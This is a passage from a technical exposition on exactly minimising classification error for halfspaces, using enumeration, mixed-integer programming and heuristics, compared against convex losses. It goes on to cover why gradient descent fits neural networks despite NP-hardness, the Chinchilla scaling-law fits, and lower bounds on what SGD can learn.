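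NP-hardness does not rule out such proofs, because it concerns the worst case as the number of examples and the dimension both grow. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), calls NP-completeness a starting point for trying other approaches, since solvers now handle many practical instances of NP-complete problems. Solvers have had only modest success with halfspaces so far. In the studies described here, every gap measured against a proven minimum comes from a dataset of fewer than 1,000 examples.

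### Enumeration in a fixed dimension

Two halfspaces that label all the training examples alike make the same mistakes, so an exact solver only has to compare labellings. Thomas Cover counted them in 1965. Take n points in k dimensions in general position, which here means that any k of them are linearly independent. The number of labellings that homogeneous halfspaces can produce is

L(n, k) = 2·[ C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, k−1) ],

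where C(a, b) is the binomial coefficient. To see why, add a new point x to n old ones. Every labelling of the old points extends to x in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when some halfspace with its boundary through x produces it, because a tiny tilt then puts x on either side. A boundary through x ignores the direction of x, so these halfspaces are homogeneous halfspaces in k − 1 dimensions. Hence

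L(n + 1, k) = L(n, k) + L(n, k − 1),

and the formula follows from L(1, k) = L(n, 1) = 2.

For n = 1,000 the count is 999,002 in dimension 3 and about 10⁴⁰ in dimension 20. Both are tiny fractions of the 10³⁰¹ possible labellings, but a computer checking a billion labellings a second would still need more than 10²³ years for dimension 20.

Nguyen and Sanner (2013), in *Algorithms for Direct 0–1 Loss Optimization in Binary Classification*, proposed a simple way to search the labellings that Cover's formula counts, and He and Little proved that it finds the minimum. With D features and a threshold, it is enough to try the boundaries that pass through D of the examples. This works because the boundary of the best halfspace can be moved until it touches D examples without passing over any. The predictions on the other n − D examples stay the same, and a tiny tilt can put each of the D touching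 examples on its correct side. So the solver computes the boundary through every set of D examples and counts the mistakes m on the rest. Reversing the halfspace gives n − D − m mistakes, so one count covers both orientations.

This takes about n^(D+1) steps, apart from a factor that depends on D. For 1,000 examples, there are about 500,000 pairs to try with two features and 166 million triples with three. In He and Little's timings on synthetic data with one, two, three and four features, the running time grew like n^2.0, n^3.1, n^4.1 and n^4.9 respectively. They give a worst-case time of 1.2 seconds for 150 examples with three features.

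The same approach extends to other classes but requires much more computation. For networks with D input features and one hidden layer of K neurons, *Deep-ICE* (He and Miao, 2025) gives an exact algorithm that takes about n^(DK+1) steps, or n¹⁰ with three features and three neurons.

### One binary variable per example

A mixed-integer programme is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. To minimise training mistakes, give each example a variable zᵢ that is 1 if the halfspace may get the example wrong:

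minimise z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ

subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ − t) ≥ 1 − M·zᵢ and zᵢ ∈ {0, 1} for every i.

If zᵢ = 0, the example must be on the correct side with a score of at least 1. Requiring at least 1 instead of any positive score rules out no classifier, because we can multiply w and t by a large constant. If zᵢ = 1, the constraint has no effect as long as M is large enough.

General-purpose solvers handle such problems by branch and bound, which *Speeding Up Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers with Sparse Learning for Branching* (2026) describes as the core of modern solvers:

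1. Let each zᵢ take any value from 0 to 1. This relaxation is a linear program, and since it still allows every true solution, its minimum is a lower bound on the number of mistakes.
2. Pick an example whose zᵢ came out fractional and create two subproblems, one with zᵢ = 0 and one with zᵢ = 1.
3. Solve the relaxation of each. Discard a subproblem if its lower bound shows that it can't beat the best halfspace found so far.
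4. Repeat until no subproblems are left.

At any point in the search, no halfspace can make fewer mistakes than the smallest lower bound among the open subproblems. If the best halfspace so far makes 24 mistakes and the bound is 23.1, that halfspace is optimal, because the number of mistakes is a whole number. If the solver runs out of time with a bound of 14.2, the same halfspace makes at most nine more mistakes than the minimum.

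The relaxation gives a nearly useless lower bound when M is large. Setting w = 0, t = 0 and every zᵢ = 1/M satisfies all the constraints, so the bound is at most n/M. With ten examples at each corner of the XOR square, the best halfspaces make 10 mistakes. One of them has the score x₁ + x₂ − 1. Its misclassified corner has a score of −3 and label +1, so M must be at least 4 for this halfspace to be feasible. The relaxation's minimum is exactly 40/M. With M = 4 it is 10, which proves optimality without any branching, but with M = 1,000 it is 0.04.

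Choi, Cepeda and colleagues (2025), in *Rank-one convexification for quadratic optimization problems with step function penalties*, point out a connection with the hinge loss. In the relaxation, the best zᵢ is the example's hinge loss divided by M, as long as this is below 1. The first step of the exact method therefore amounts to training with the hinge loss, and the remaining steps are needed to reach the exact minimum.

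If M is too small, the computed minimum can be higher than the true one. In *Tightening big Ms in integer programming formulations for support vector machines*, Baldomero-Naranjo, Martínez-Merino and Rodríguez-Chía (2024) minimise the ramp loss plus a penalty on w, and give a five-point dataset for which setting M = 5 raises the computed minimum from 23 to 25.8. They find a safe M for each data point by solving a series of easier continuous problems.

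Cover's count also limits the size of the search tree if each branch fixes the predicted label of one example and the solver discards a branch as soon as no halfspace fits all the labels fixed so far. After m examples, at most L(m, k) branches remain, so the tree has polynomial size in any fixed dimension. *Coordinate Optimality Reformulation for Mixed-Integer Convex Programs with Indicators* (2026) proves a bound of this kind for a related family of problems. This bound does not apply to the big-M programme, because zᵢ = 1 allows a mistake without forcing one.

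Nguyen and Sanner's branch and bound fixes predicted labels but checks them with a test weaker than linear separability. It rejects a branch only if an example with one predicted label lies inside the convex hull of the examples with the other. The XOR corners pass this test although no halfspace separates their two labels. He and Little extrapolate from timings on small samples that this solver would need about 10¹⁰ seconds, or 317 years, for 150 examples with three features.

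### How far a commercial solver gets

Choi and colleagues tested the commercial solver Gurobi 12 on synthetic data with 100 examples. The two classes were Gaussian clouds with centres one unit apart and a standard deviation σ in each direction, and two thirds of the datasets also had outliers. The task was to find the widest margin with at most k = 10, 20 or 30 examples misclassified or inside the margin. Gurobi ran with M = 1,000, 20 threads and a ten-minute time limit.

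With ten features and σ = 0.5, Gurobi proved optimality in 42 of the 43 problems for which it found any solution, taking an average of one to three and a half minutes depending on k. The largest searches averaged 3.7 million subproblems. With 30 features it solved 4 of 45 problems, and with 50 features it solved none. Problems were harder when the classes overlapped more. At σ = 1.0, it solved 3 of 30 problems with ten features and none with 20 or more. At σ = 0.2, the data were almost separable and the solver took only seconds. It finished none of the problems with 200 or more examples.

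Faster hardware and software have helped little. In 2011, J. Paul Brooks used a similar formulation and solved 39% of 1,425 test problems. On the rest, after ten minutes, the proven lower bound was on average more than 70% below the value of the best solution found.

Choi and colleagues derive tighter convex relaxations that avoid M. With 30 features, σ = 1.0 and k = 30, Gurobi's lower bound after ten minutes was 80% below the best known solution. One of the new relaxations reduced this gap to 40% in 0.2 seconds, and another reduced it to 14.5% in 21 seconds. But with ten features, where Gurobi does best, the new bounds were mostly much worse than Gurobi's.

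### Heuristics that work on the count itself

Stephen Gallant's pocket algorithm (1990) addresses the Perceptron's failure to stop on non-separable data. It runs the usual updates on randomly chosen examples and keeps the weight vector with the fewest training mistakes so far "in its pocket". Given enough time, it finds a minimiser with probability as close to 1 as we like, but this can take prohibitively long because the updates do not depend on the total number of mistakes.

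Coordinate search does pay attention to it. *Optimizing 0/1 Loss for Perceptrons by Random Coordinate Descent* (2007) picks a random direction d and finds the step a for which w + a·d makes the fewest mistakes. This can be done exactly, although the count has no useful gradient. The score of example i is w·xᵢ + a(d·xᵢ), which changes sign only at

a = −(w·xᵢ)/(d·xᵢ).

Sorting these n values and updating the count at each one in turn finds the best step in time of order n·log n, plus the time to compute the inner products. In the earlier outlier example on the line, one such step from the hinge minimiser at w = −0.05 reaches a positive w and cuts the error from 90% to 10%. With more weights, the search can get stuck where changing any single coordinate doesn't help, so the method uses random directions. Li and Lin (2007) state in *Perceptron Learning with RCD Algorithm* that sufficiently random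 directions guarantee convergence to a global minimum in the long run. The method usually had a lower training error than the pocket algorithm and other Perceptron variants, but these comparisons don't measure how far its error was from the minimum.

Nguyen and Sanner tried two other local searches, both starting from an SVM. The first is a faster version of the enumeration. It starts with the boundary through D examples near the SVM's boundary, swaps one of the D for another example whenever this reduces the number of mistakes, and stops when no swap helps. The second minimises a sigmoid loss, makes the sigmoid steeper in stages, and tries a range of values for each weight to escape local minima.

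Restarting any of these searches from random points and keeping the best result reduces the chance of ending at a bad local minimum. The best result also gives branch and bound a better starting halfspace, so it can discard more subproblems.

### Gaps on the training sample

He and Little compared the exact minimum with logistic regression and SVMs on six small datasets from the public UCI repository. This table shows the training error on each whole dataset and the average test error from five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the data and tests on the remaining fifth, once for each fifth. All figures are percentages.

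| Examples, features | Exact, training | Logistic, training | SVM, training | Exact, test | Logistic, test | SVM, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72, 5 | 19.4 | 26.4 | 22.8 | 38.7 | 41.3 | 40.0 |
| 89, 6 | 4.5 | 10.1 | 8.9 | 16.7 | 17.8 | 14.4 |
| 283, 3 | 23.0 | 26.9 | 27.9 | 25.6 | 27.7 | 28.8 |
| 502, 4 | 21.3 | 24.5 | 25.5 | 25.9 | 26.7 | 27.3 |
| 704, 2 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
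| 975, 3 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

The training gap is 3 to 7 percentage points on the three datasets where the best halfspace misclassifies about a fifth of the examples. On the two largest datasets, where few examples are misclassified, the gap is below one point. He and Little also fitted quadratic boundaries to four noisy synthetic datasets of 100 points in the plane. The exact minimiser made 9, 16, 17 and 16 mistakes, against 17, 26, 21 and 22 for an SVM with a degree-2 kernel.

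Nguyen and Sanner used larger datasets but stopped their exact methods after 300 seconds, so the best counts below are not proven minima. The true gaps are at least as large as those shown. For the noisy version, they added 10% random points, all with the same label and spread over twice the range of the data.

| Dataset | Examples, features | Logistic / SVM mistakes | Best found | Logistic / SVM, with noise | Best found, with noise |
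|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 683, 10 | 19 / 18 | 10 | 51 / 52 | 39 |
| Liver | 345, 6 | 99 / 99 | 89 | 152 / 154 | 102 |
| Cmc | 1,473, 9 | 468 / 464 | 418 | 585 / 585 | 504 |
| Heart | 270, 13 | 39 / 39 | 25 | 54 / 55 | 42 |
| Indian | 583, 10 | 154 / 154 | 146 | 188 / 191 | 178 |
| Pima | 768, 8 | 166 / 166 | 156 | 230 / 235 | 194 |
| Sonar | 208, 60 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 19 / 18 | 2 |

On the original data, minimising a convex loss gives an error rate 1 to 5 percentage points above that of the best halfspace found, except on Sonar, where 60 features make the 208 examples separable and the gap is zero. Outliers widen the gap on six of the seven datasets, and on Liver it grows from 10 mistakes to 50. In a separate illustration with 300 points in the plane, 10% of them outliers, the optimal halfspace makes 39 mistakes and the halfspaces fitted with convex losses make at least 61.

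The direct methods also differ in how many mistakes they make and how long they take. On the noisy Liver data, the sigmoid method made 104 mistakes, the swapping search 111 and the interrupted branch and bound 146. No method was best on every dataset. On the original data, logistic regression and the SVM took at most about half a second, the sigmoid method 0.4 to 4.3 seconds and the swapping search 16 to 313 seconds.

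### Gaps on fresh data

Much of the exact minimiser's training advantage disappears on new examples. In He and Little's cross-validation runs, its average lead over logistic regression was 3.2 points on the training folds and 1.4 on the test folds. Its lead over the SVM fell from 3.9 points to 0.8. He and Little's table supports their conclusion that exact minimisation does not necessarily overfit, but the test leads are too small to be strong evidence that it generalises better. One dataset has only 72 examples, so a test fold holds about 14 and a single example changes the test error by about 7 points. On that dataset, the exact minimiser's test error was about 20 points above its training error, so estimation error mattered more than the choice of optimiser.

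With more data, a training gap should carry over to fresh examples, and results on one of He and Little's larger datasets are consistent with this. It has three features and 51,433 examples, too many for exhaustive search, so they ran the exact solver on small subsets chosen by a heuristic. The resulting halfspace had a test error of 13.3%, against 17.3% for the SVM and 20.3% for logistic regression, and each method's training error was almost the same as its test error. The SVM's training error is therefore at least 3.8 points above the minimum, and the gap on test data was similar, at 4 points. On another dataset, with 3,810 examples and seven features, the heuristic had a lower training error than the other two methods but a slightly higher test error, 7.5% against 7.2%.

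Without added outliers, Nguyen and Sanner found no clear difference in test error between the methods. With 10% outliers, the sigmoid method had the lowest test error on five of seven datasets. Its largest lead over the SVM was 3 points, on Pima, where the standard deviations were also about 3 points.

Choi and colleagues separate the effects of overlap and outliers most clearly, because they know the true boundary of their synthetic data. They trained on 100 examples and tested on 100,000 clean ones. Each cell gives the test error of the hinge loss, then that of the mixed-integer programme that limits the count to k. They chose k on a validation set and stopped Gurobi after three minutes for each k, so the second figure does not always come from an exact solution.

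| σ | No outliers | 10% in one distant cluster | 10% widely scattered | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0% / 1.1% | 9.2% / 1.2% | 1.3% / 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 17.9% / 18.8% | 27.5% / 19.7% | 19.9% / 19.4% | 15.9% |
| 1.0 | 34.0% / 35.1% | 40.6% / 36.9% | 36.4% / 35.4% | 30.9% |

Without outliers, the hinge loss does slightly better, however much the classes overlap. The clouds are symmetric around the line joining their centres, so the direction that minimises the expected hinge loss is also the best direction for the error count, and exactly minimising the count mainly fits noise in the sample. A distant cluster of mislabelled points breaks the symmetry. At σ = 0.2, the hinge loss has an average error of 9.2%, but it usually does well and sometimes has an error above 50%. Choosing the limit k took between 9 minutes and an hour on average, depending on the number of features,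 while tuning the hinge loss took less than a second.

For 200 to 1,000 examples, Choi and colleagues could use only their faster convex relaxation. With clustered outliers and σ = 0.2, the relaxation's average error was 1.1%, compared with 2.1% for the hinge loss, so the hinge loss fails less often when there are more examples.

On five UCI datasets with 90 to 1,000 examples, Choi and colleagues randomly flipped up to 30% of the training and validation labels. With the flips, average test error rose from 20.8% to 29.9% for the hinge loss and from 22.7% to 30.1% for the relaxation. Neither method was consistently better across the datasets. The relaxation only approximates the error count, so these results don't show how an exact minimiser would perform under heavy label noise.

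## Why gradient descent fits large neural networks despite the hardness results

Gradient descent routinely brings neural networks with millions of weights to zero training error on tens of thousands of examples, while exact solvers struggle to find the best halfspace for a few hundred. Training a network is NP-hard too, even when a perfect fit exists. But the proofs assume a network of fixed size and a growing dataset, and practitioners often use networks with more weights than examples.

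### Small networks are hard to train

Blum and Rivest, in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, consider a network in which two hidden threshold units receive the n binary inputs and a third threshold unit combines their outputs. They prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any weights classify all the training examples correctly. For a single threshold unit, which is a halfspace, this problem is a linear program, so two extra units are enough to make the realizable case hard.

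They reduce from set splitting, the NP-hard problem of dividing some elements into two parts so that no group on a given list lies entirely within one part. The dataset has one coordinate for each element:

- The origin has label +1.
- Every element becomes an example with label −1, with a 1 in its own coordinate and 0 elsewhere.
- Every group becomes an example with label +1, with a 1 in the coordinate of each of its members.

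Suppose the output unit answers +1 exactly when both hidden units do. Given a valid split, each hidden unit can reject the elements of one part by giving them weight −1, giving all other elements weight n, and answering +1 when the total is above −½. Every group has a member outside that part, whose weight of n outweighs all the −1s. Both units therefore accept every group, and the network makes no mistakes.

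Conversely, take any two hidden units that fit the data. For each element, at least one of them rejects it. If a unit rejected every member of some group, then moving from the origin to any of those members would take the unit's score below the threshold. The group's point combines all these moves, so the unit would reject that point too, which contradicts its +1 label. Assigning each element to a unit that rejects it therefore gives a valid split. Six more examples in three extra dimensions rule out other ways of combining the hidden units.

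Blum and Rivest also show that a larger class can make fitting easy. If the output unit computes the XOR of the two hidden units, training is still NP-hard when inputs can take three values. But the XOR of two halfspaces depends only on the sign of the product of two linear functions, which is a quadratic polynomial. If such a network fits the data perfectly, linear programming over all products of two inputs therefore finds a predictor that does too, though it doesn't find the network.

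Modern networks mostly use smoother units, such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, w·x). *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2020) studies sums and differences of k ReLUs trained with the squared loss. The table compares its results with those for threshold units.

| Network and loss | A perfect fit exists | No perfect fit exists |
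|---|---|---|
| One threshold unit, error count | linear program | NP-hard |
| Three threshold units, error count | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| One ReLU, squared loss | linear program | NP-hard |
| k ReLUs for a fixed k ≥ 2, squared loss | NP-hard | NP-hard |

If a single ReLU can fit the data perfectly, a linear program can find its weights by requiring w·x = y where y is positive and w·x ≤ 0 where y is zero. If no perfect fit exists, even getting within a large factor of the smallest squared error is NP-hard. With two or more ReLUs, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error within any factor of the minimum, however large, unless P = NP. When the minimum is zero, such an algorithm would have to find a perfect fit, which is itself NP-hard.

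Getting within an additive error ε of the minimum is easier. If the weights and data are bounded, an algorithm by Goel and colleagues does this in time 2^(O(k⁵/ε²)) multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the data. They also gave lower bounds on how the running time depends on ε, but these bounds rest on two assumptions that each imply the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the disproof of that hypothesis in October 2026 leaves them unsupported. The disproof does not affect the NP-hardness results.

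### More weights than examples

If the number of hidden units can grow with the dataset, a perfect fit is easy to construct. Given n distinct inputs with any labels, almost any direction v makes the values z = v·x all different. We sort the examples by z and give hidden unit j the output max(0, z − b_j), with the threshold b_j just below the j-th value. Unit j is then zero on all earlier examples, so we can set the output weights one at a time, the first to fit the first example, the second to correct the second example without disturbing the first, and so on. This network has n hidden units and about 2n + d parameters for d-dimensional inputs.

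Every sample without contradictory labels is therefore realizable for a network this large. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Goel and colleagues, in which the number of ReLUs, k, is fixed. Deciding whether two ReLUs can fit the same data is still NP-hard.

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that ordinary training also fits arbitrary labels. They took the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. A network with about 1.6 million weights, or 33 per image, still reached 100% training accuracy. Its accuracy on test images was about 10%, the same as guessing. With the true labels and no regularisation, the same network also fitted the training set perfectly and classified about 86% of test images correctly. A bound on test error based only on what the network can fit must be the same in both cases, so it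 can't explain the 86%.

### Why gradient descent reaches zero loss

The construction shows that a perfect fit exists, but not that gradient descent will find one. The usual proof for wide networks relies on an inequality that Boris Polyak and Stanisław Łojasiewicz studied in 1963. Let f_i(w) be the network's output on example i, and let the training loss be

L(w) = ½ Σ (f_i(w) − y_i)².

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality requires that, for some μ > 0,

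½‖∇L(w)‖² ≥ μ·L(w).

The gradient can then be zero only where the loss is zero, so gradient descent can't get stuck anywhere else. Suppose also that the gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. A step of size 1/β then gives

L(w_next) ≤ L(w) − ‖∇L(w)‖²/(2β) ≤ (1 − μ/β)·L(w).

The first inequality follows from the limit on how fast the gradient changes, and the second from the PL inequality. The loss shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step, which is called linear convergence. If μ/β is 0.001, about 6,900 steps reduce the loss a thousandfold. With labels of +1 and −1, a misclassified example contributes at least ½ to L, so the network makes no training mistakes once L is below ½.

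None of this requires convexity. Take a network with two weights and output ab, and one example with target 1, so that L = ½(ab − 1)². The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have zero loss, but their midpoint (0, 0) has a loss of ½, so L isn't convex. Here

½‖∇L‖² = (a² + b²)·L,

and the PL inequality holds wherever a² + b² is at least μ. Starting from (2, 0) and taking very small steps, a² − b² stays at 4, so a² + b² never falls below 4 and the loss goes to zero. Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent never moves.

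For a general network, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the n outputs with respect to the weights, with one row for each example. The gradient of L is Jᵀ(f − y), so

½‖∇L‖² = ½(f − y)ᵀJJᵀ(f − y) ≥ λ·L,

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the n × n matrix JJᵀ, known as the tangent kernel. If the network has fewer weights than examples, λ is zero and the inequality guarantees nothing. This is where the proof needs the extra weights.

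Having enough weights is not enough, because λ must also stay above some μ throughout training. With small steps, the weights travel at most √(2L₀/μ), where L₀ is the initial loss, so it is sufficient for λ to exceed μ everywhere within that distance of the starting point. For very wide networks with random initial weights of a suitable size, this holds with high probability if no two inputs are parallel. Each weight moves so little that JJᵀ hardly changes, and the network behaves almost like a linear model on fixed features.

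These proofs can require enormous widths. A 2018 proof by Simon Du and colleagues for two-layer ReLU networks needed a width of order n⁶ for n training examples, or about 10²⁴ units for 10,000 examples. Later proofs need far fewer units. But practical networks often change their features substantially during training, so these proofs don't fully explain why gradient descent fits them.

### What a perfect fit leaves open

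As with feature expansion, we can't learn anything about opt for halfspaces or small networks from a perfect fit by a class that can fit any labels. The bound opt + 2α doesn't help either, because such a class has VC dimension at least n.

Predictors that fit the training data perfectly can have different error rates on fresh data. Suppose the true labels follow a halfspace and noise flips 10% of them at random, in training and on fresh data. The halfspace then has an error of 10%. A predictor that copies the label of the nearest training input makes no training mistakes. With plenty of data, it is wrong on a fresh example when exactly one of the fresh label and the copied label is flipped, which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. Other predictors with a perfect fit do better because each flipped label affects only a tiny region around its input. The network that fit the random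 CIFAR-10 labels did no better than guessing on fresh examples.

The hardness results for improper learners apply to networks of any size. Under Daniely's K-XOR assumption, for any polynomial-time training method, there are distributions on which some halfspace is almost perfect but the trained network predicts fresh labels hardly better than a coin toss, even if it fits the training set perfectly. Overparameterisation therefore doesn't make agnostic learning easy in the worst case, even though it makes the training error easy to minimise.

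### Language models and the fitted scaling law

Large language models are usually trained in the opposite regime, with more training tokens (words or pieces of words) than weights. Chinchilla, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2022, has 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per weight. It learned to predict each token from those before it, using a cross-entropy loss. No model can do this perfectly, because the same opening words can continue in many ways.

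Training makes roughly one pass over the text, so nearly every batch is new to the model. The loss on each batch, measured before the update, therefore estimates the loss on fresh text, and memorisation has little effect on it. The remaining question is how close training comes to the best network of the given size.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to their final losses. As *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives it, the loss with N weights and D tokens is

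L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

In this formula, α and β are fitted exponents, and each term corresponds roughly to a part of the error decomposition. E is the irreducible loss, A/N^α is the approximation error of a network with N weights, and B/D^β is the loss from training on only D tokens. The last term combines estimation and optimisation error, because in a single pass more data also means more steps.

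Researchers fit the five constants by minimising the gap between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses, using a Huber loss to limit the influence of outliers. *Large Language Model Scaling Laws for Neural Quantum States in Quantum Chemistry* (2025) describes the procedure and notes that the values are disputed. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the original data from a plot and found that the published constants did not fit the data well. Hoffmann's team traced the problem to an optimisation error, because their fitting algorithm had stopped too early. A later fit in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) has nearly the same constants as the 2024 correction. This table divides up the loss predicted for Chinchilla, in natural-log units per token, using the original constants and the 2026 ones.

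| Fit | E | Size term | Data term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as published | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| 2026 | 1.82 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 1.97 |

The totals differ by less than 2%, but the data term in the first fit is more than twice as large as in the second. The formula can therefore predict the loss well even when its individual terms are uncertain.

The exponents also determine how to divide a computing budget. Computation grows like N·D, and for a fixed N·D the loss is lowest when

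α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β.

For Chinchilla, the two sides are 0.028 and 0.027 with the 2026 constants, so its 20 tokens per weight are close to the best choice. With the 2022 constants, they are 0.028 and 0.046, so a smaller model trained on more text would be better.

Recent work has tested both the constants and the methods for estimating them:

- *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* recalculates the fit with three ways of counting a model's weights and finds no meaningful change in the constants.
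- *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) examines a popular shortcut, which fits a parabola to the loss of models of different sizes trained with the same computation. The true curve is the sum of a falling and a rising exponential in log N. When α and β differ, the curve is lopsided and the parabola's minimum can be in the wrong place.
- *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) concerns the choice of training runs. If every run uses 20 tokens per weight, N and D always rise together, and the fit can't reliably separate their effects.
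- *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports that kernel regression and a small neural network predict held-out runs better than the formula does.

Even a perfect fit wouldn't show how far a trained network is from the best network of the same size, because the formula is fitted to the losses that a particular training method reached. Suppose that, at every size, some other setting of the weights had a loss 0.05 lower, but the method never found it. The measured losses would be the same, and the fitted E would include the extra 0.05. If the gap shrank as networks grew, the fit would include it in A/N^α instead. As D grows without limit, the formula gives the loss that this method approaches, which may be above the minimum for that size.

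Measuring how far a trained network's loss is from the minimum would require a lower bound on the loss over all settings of the weights, like the bounds that branch and bound gives for halfspaces. No practical method gives a useful bound for a large language model.

### Functions that gradient descent learns slowly or not at all

For some simple functions, the distance from the minimum is known to be large. A k-sparse parity is the product of k of D inputs, each +1 or −1, and the learner must find which k. According to *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026), a network can represent this function with a number of hidden units proportional to k, for any D.

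Learning is difficult because the gradient carries almost no information about which inputs matter. For random inputs, any two different parities are uncorrelated, so if a function's average square is at most 1, its squared correlations with all the k-sparse parities add up to at most 1. There are C(D, k) of these parities, so the typical correlation is at most about 1/√C(D, k). With the squared loss, the labels affect the expected gradient only through such correlations. For D = 100 and k = 10, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ parities and the typical correlation is at most about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which takes trillions of examples to distinguish from chance. For k = 3, there are only 161,700 parities, and learning is slow but feasible.

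A network can compensate by starting with many different hidden units, some of which happen to correlate with the target. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* proves that, for a broad class of learning methods, the number of effectively different units needed at the start grows with C(D, k), even though a few units are enough to represent the final function.

Parities have discrete inputs, but the problem also occurs with Gaussian inputs and noiseless labels. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (2020) proves that gradient descent can't learn some functions in polynomial time even though a network with a single hidden layer computes them exactly.

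Many such bounds treat gradient descent as a statistical query (SQ) algorithm, which receives averages with possibly adversarial errors. In ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the errors come from random examples. This difference can matter, as Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon showed by designing an artificial network on which SGD learns parities by simulating Gaussian elimination. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) therefore proves lower bounds for plain SGD directly.

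A multi-index model is a function that depends on a d-dimensional input only through its projections onto a few unknown directions. Barzilai and Shamir consider Gaussian inputs and the correlation loss, which is lower when outputs correlate more with the target. Suppose the target depends on one direction u. While a hidden unit's weight vector is nearly perpendicular to u, the expected gradient is tiny, and the noise from individual examples dominates. The weight vector then moves much like a random walk, and the cosine of its angle to u stays around 1/√d.

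The time this takes to change depends on the target's information exponent k*, the lowest degree (at least 1) of a polynomial that correlates with the target. At a cosine of 1/√d, the expected gradient is of order d^(−(k*−1)/2). Averaging over T examples reduces the noise to about 1/√T, so the signal exceeds the noise only after about d^(k*−1) steps. For the target (u·x)²·exp(−(u·x)²), k* is 4, so with d = 1,000 SGD needs on the order of a billion examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Most functions have an exponent of 1 or 2 and are much easier. Reusing batches or transforming the labels can reduce the number of examples needed.

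Periodic functions are even harder to learn. Barzilai and Shamir prove that if the target is sin(u·x), where u has length √d, SGD on a two-layer network makes almost no progress for exp(d^(1/3)) steps. For d equal to one million, that is more than 10⁴³ steps. The proof assumes that d is large enough, the step size is at most 1/d and the width is polynomial in d. The result holds even if the hidden units compute sines, in which case a single unit with the right weights would match the target exactly.

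### Learned features and fixed features

In the kernel regime of very wide networks, gradient descent is nearly equivalent to fitting a linear model to fixed features. Networks that learn new features can do better. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (2020) gives input distributions under which gradient descent learns sparse parities but no linear model over a reasonably sized set of fixed features can. However, Malach, Kamath and colleagues (2021) show in *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* that, under certain conditions, gradient descent can reach a small error only if a related tangent kernel already does better than guessing.

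Proofs that networks beat fixed features all assumed a particular input distribution. In *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?* (Conference on Learning Theory, COLT), Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026) asked whether this assumption was necessary. Their question concerns the dimension complexity of a class, which is the smallest number of fixed features over which every hypothesis in the class becomes a halfspace. In *VALG*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) state one version: if SGD on a fully connected ReLU network with S weights learns a class in T steps to some error below ¼, whatever the input distribution, is the dimension complexity of the class at most a constant times T·S? A second version is whether efficient SQ learning under every distribution also implies a low dimension complexity.

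Patel (2026) answers the SQ version negatively in *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity*, using functions that output +1 when at least one of m conjunctions is true. Each conjunction has its own block of m² binary variables. Earlier work implies that this class needs at least 2^(cm) fixed features for some constant c > 0. Patel's learner uses about 2^(m^(2/3)) queries, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent.

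The learner solves a non-realizable problem on each block. If about half the labels are positive, some conjunction is true on at least 1/(3m) of the data. This conjunction is never true on a negative example, so on its own it predicts the label correctly with probability at least ½ + 1/(5m), which is 52% for m = 10. An agnostic learner for conjunctions finds a predictor that is nearly as good, and boosting then produces an accurate one.

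In October 2026 Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, proved that a two-layer ReLU network can learn the same class under every input distribution. Training takes about exp(m^(2/3)) time, again ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent, and has two stages:

1. Take one gradient step on the hidden layer, using only the sign of each derivative and adding random noise to the thresholds when computing the gradient. Some hidden units then count how many variables, or negated variables, in a certain set are true.
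2. Freeze the hidden layer and train the output weights with SGD on the logistic loss, which is a convex problem.

The counting units are rare, but a wide enough network has enough of them to detect whether a conjunction is violated. The dimension complexity is larger than any fixed power of the training time, so the advantage of learned features doesn't have to depend on the input distribution.

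Barzilai's result answers the broad question for a natural gradient method, but not the version with a fully connected network and ordinary SGD. Barzilai's network has a separate group of hidden units for each block of variables, and Barzilai leaves open whether SGD without added noise can do as well. For the version with a fully connected network and ordinary SGD, an AI system built by Zhang and colleagues proved that the advantage disappears in a special case. If a two-layer ReLU network has no thresholds, f(x) − f(−x) is linear in x, because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z. If every target also reverses its label when x changes sign, and the error is small enough, every function in the class is a halfspace over the original inputs.

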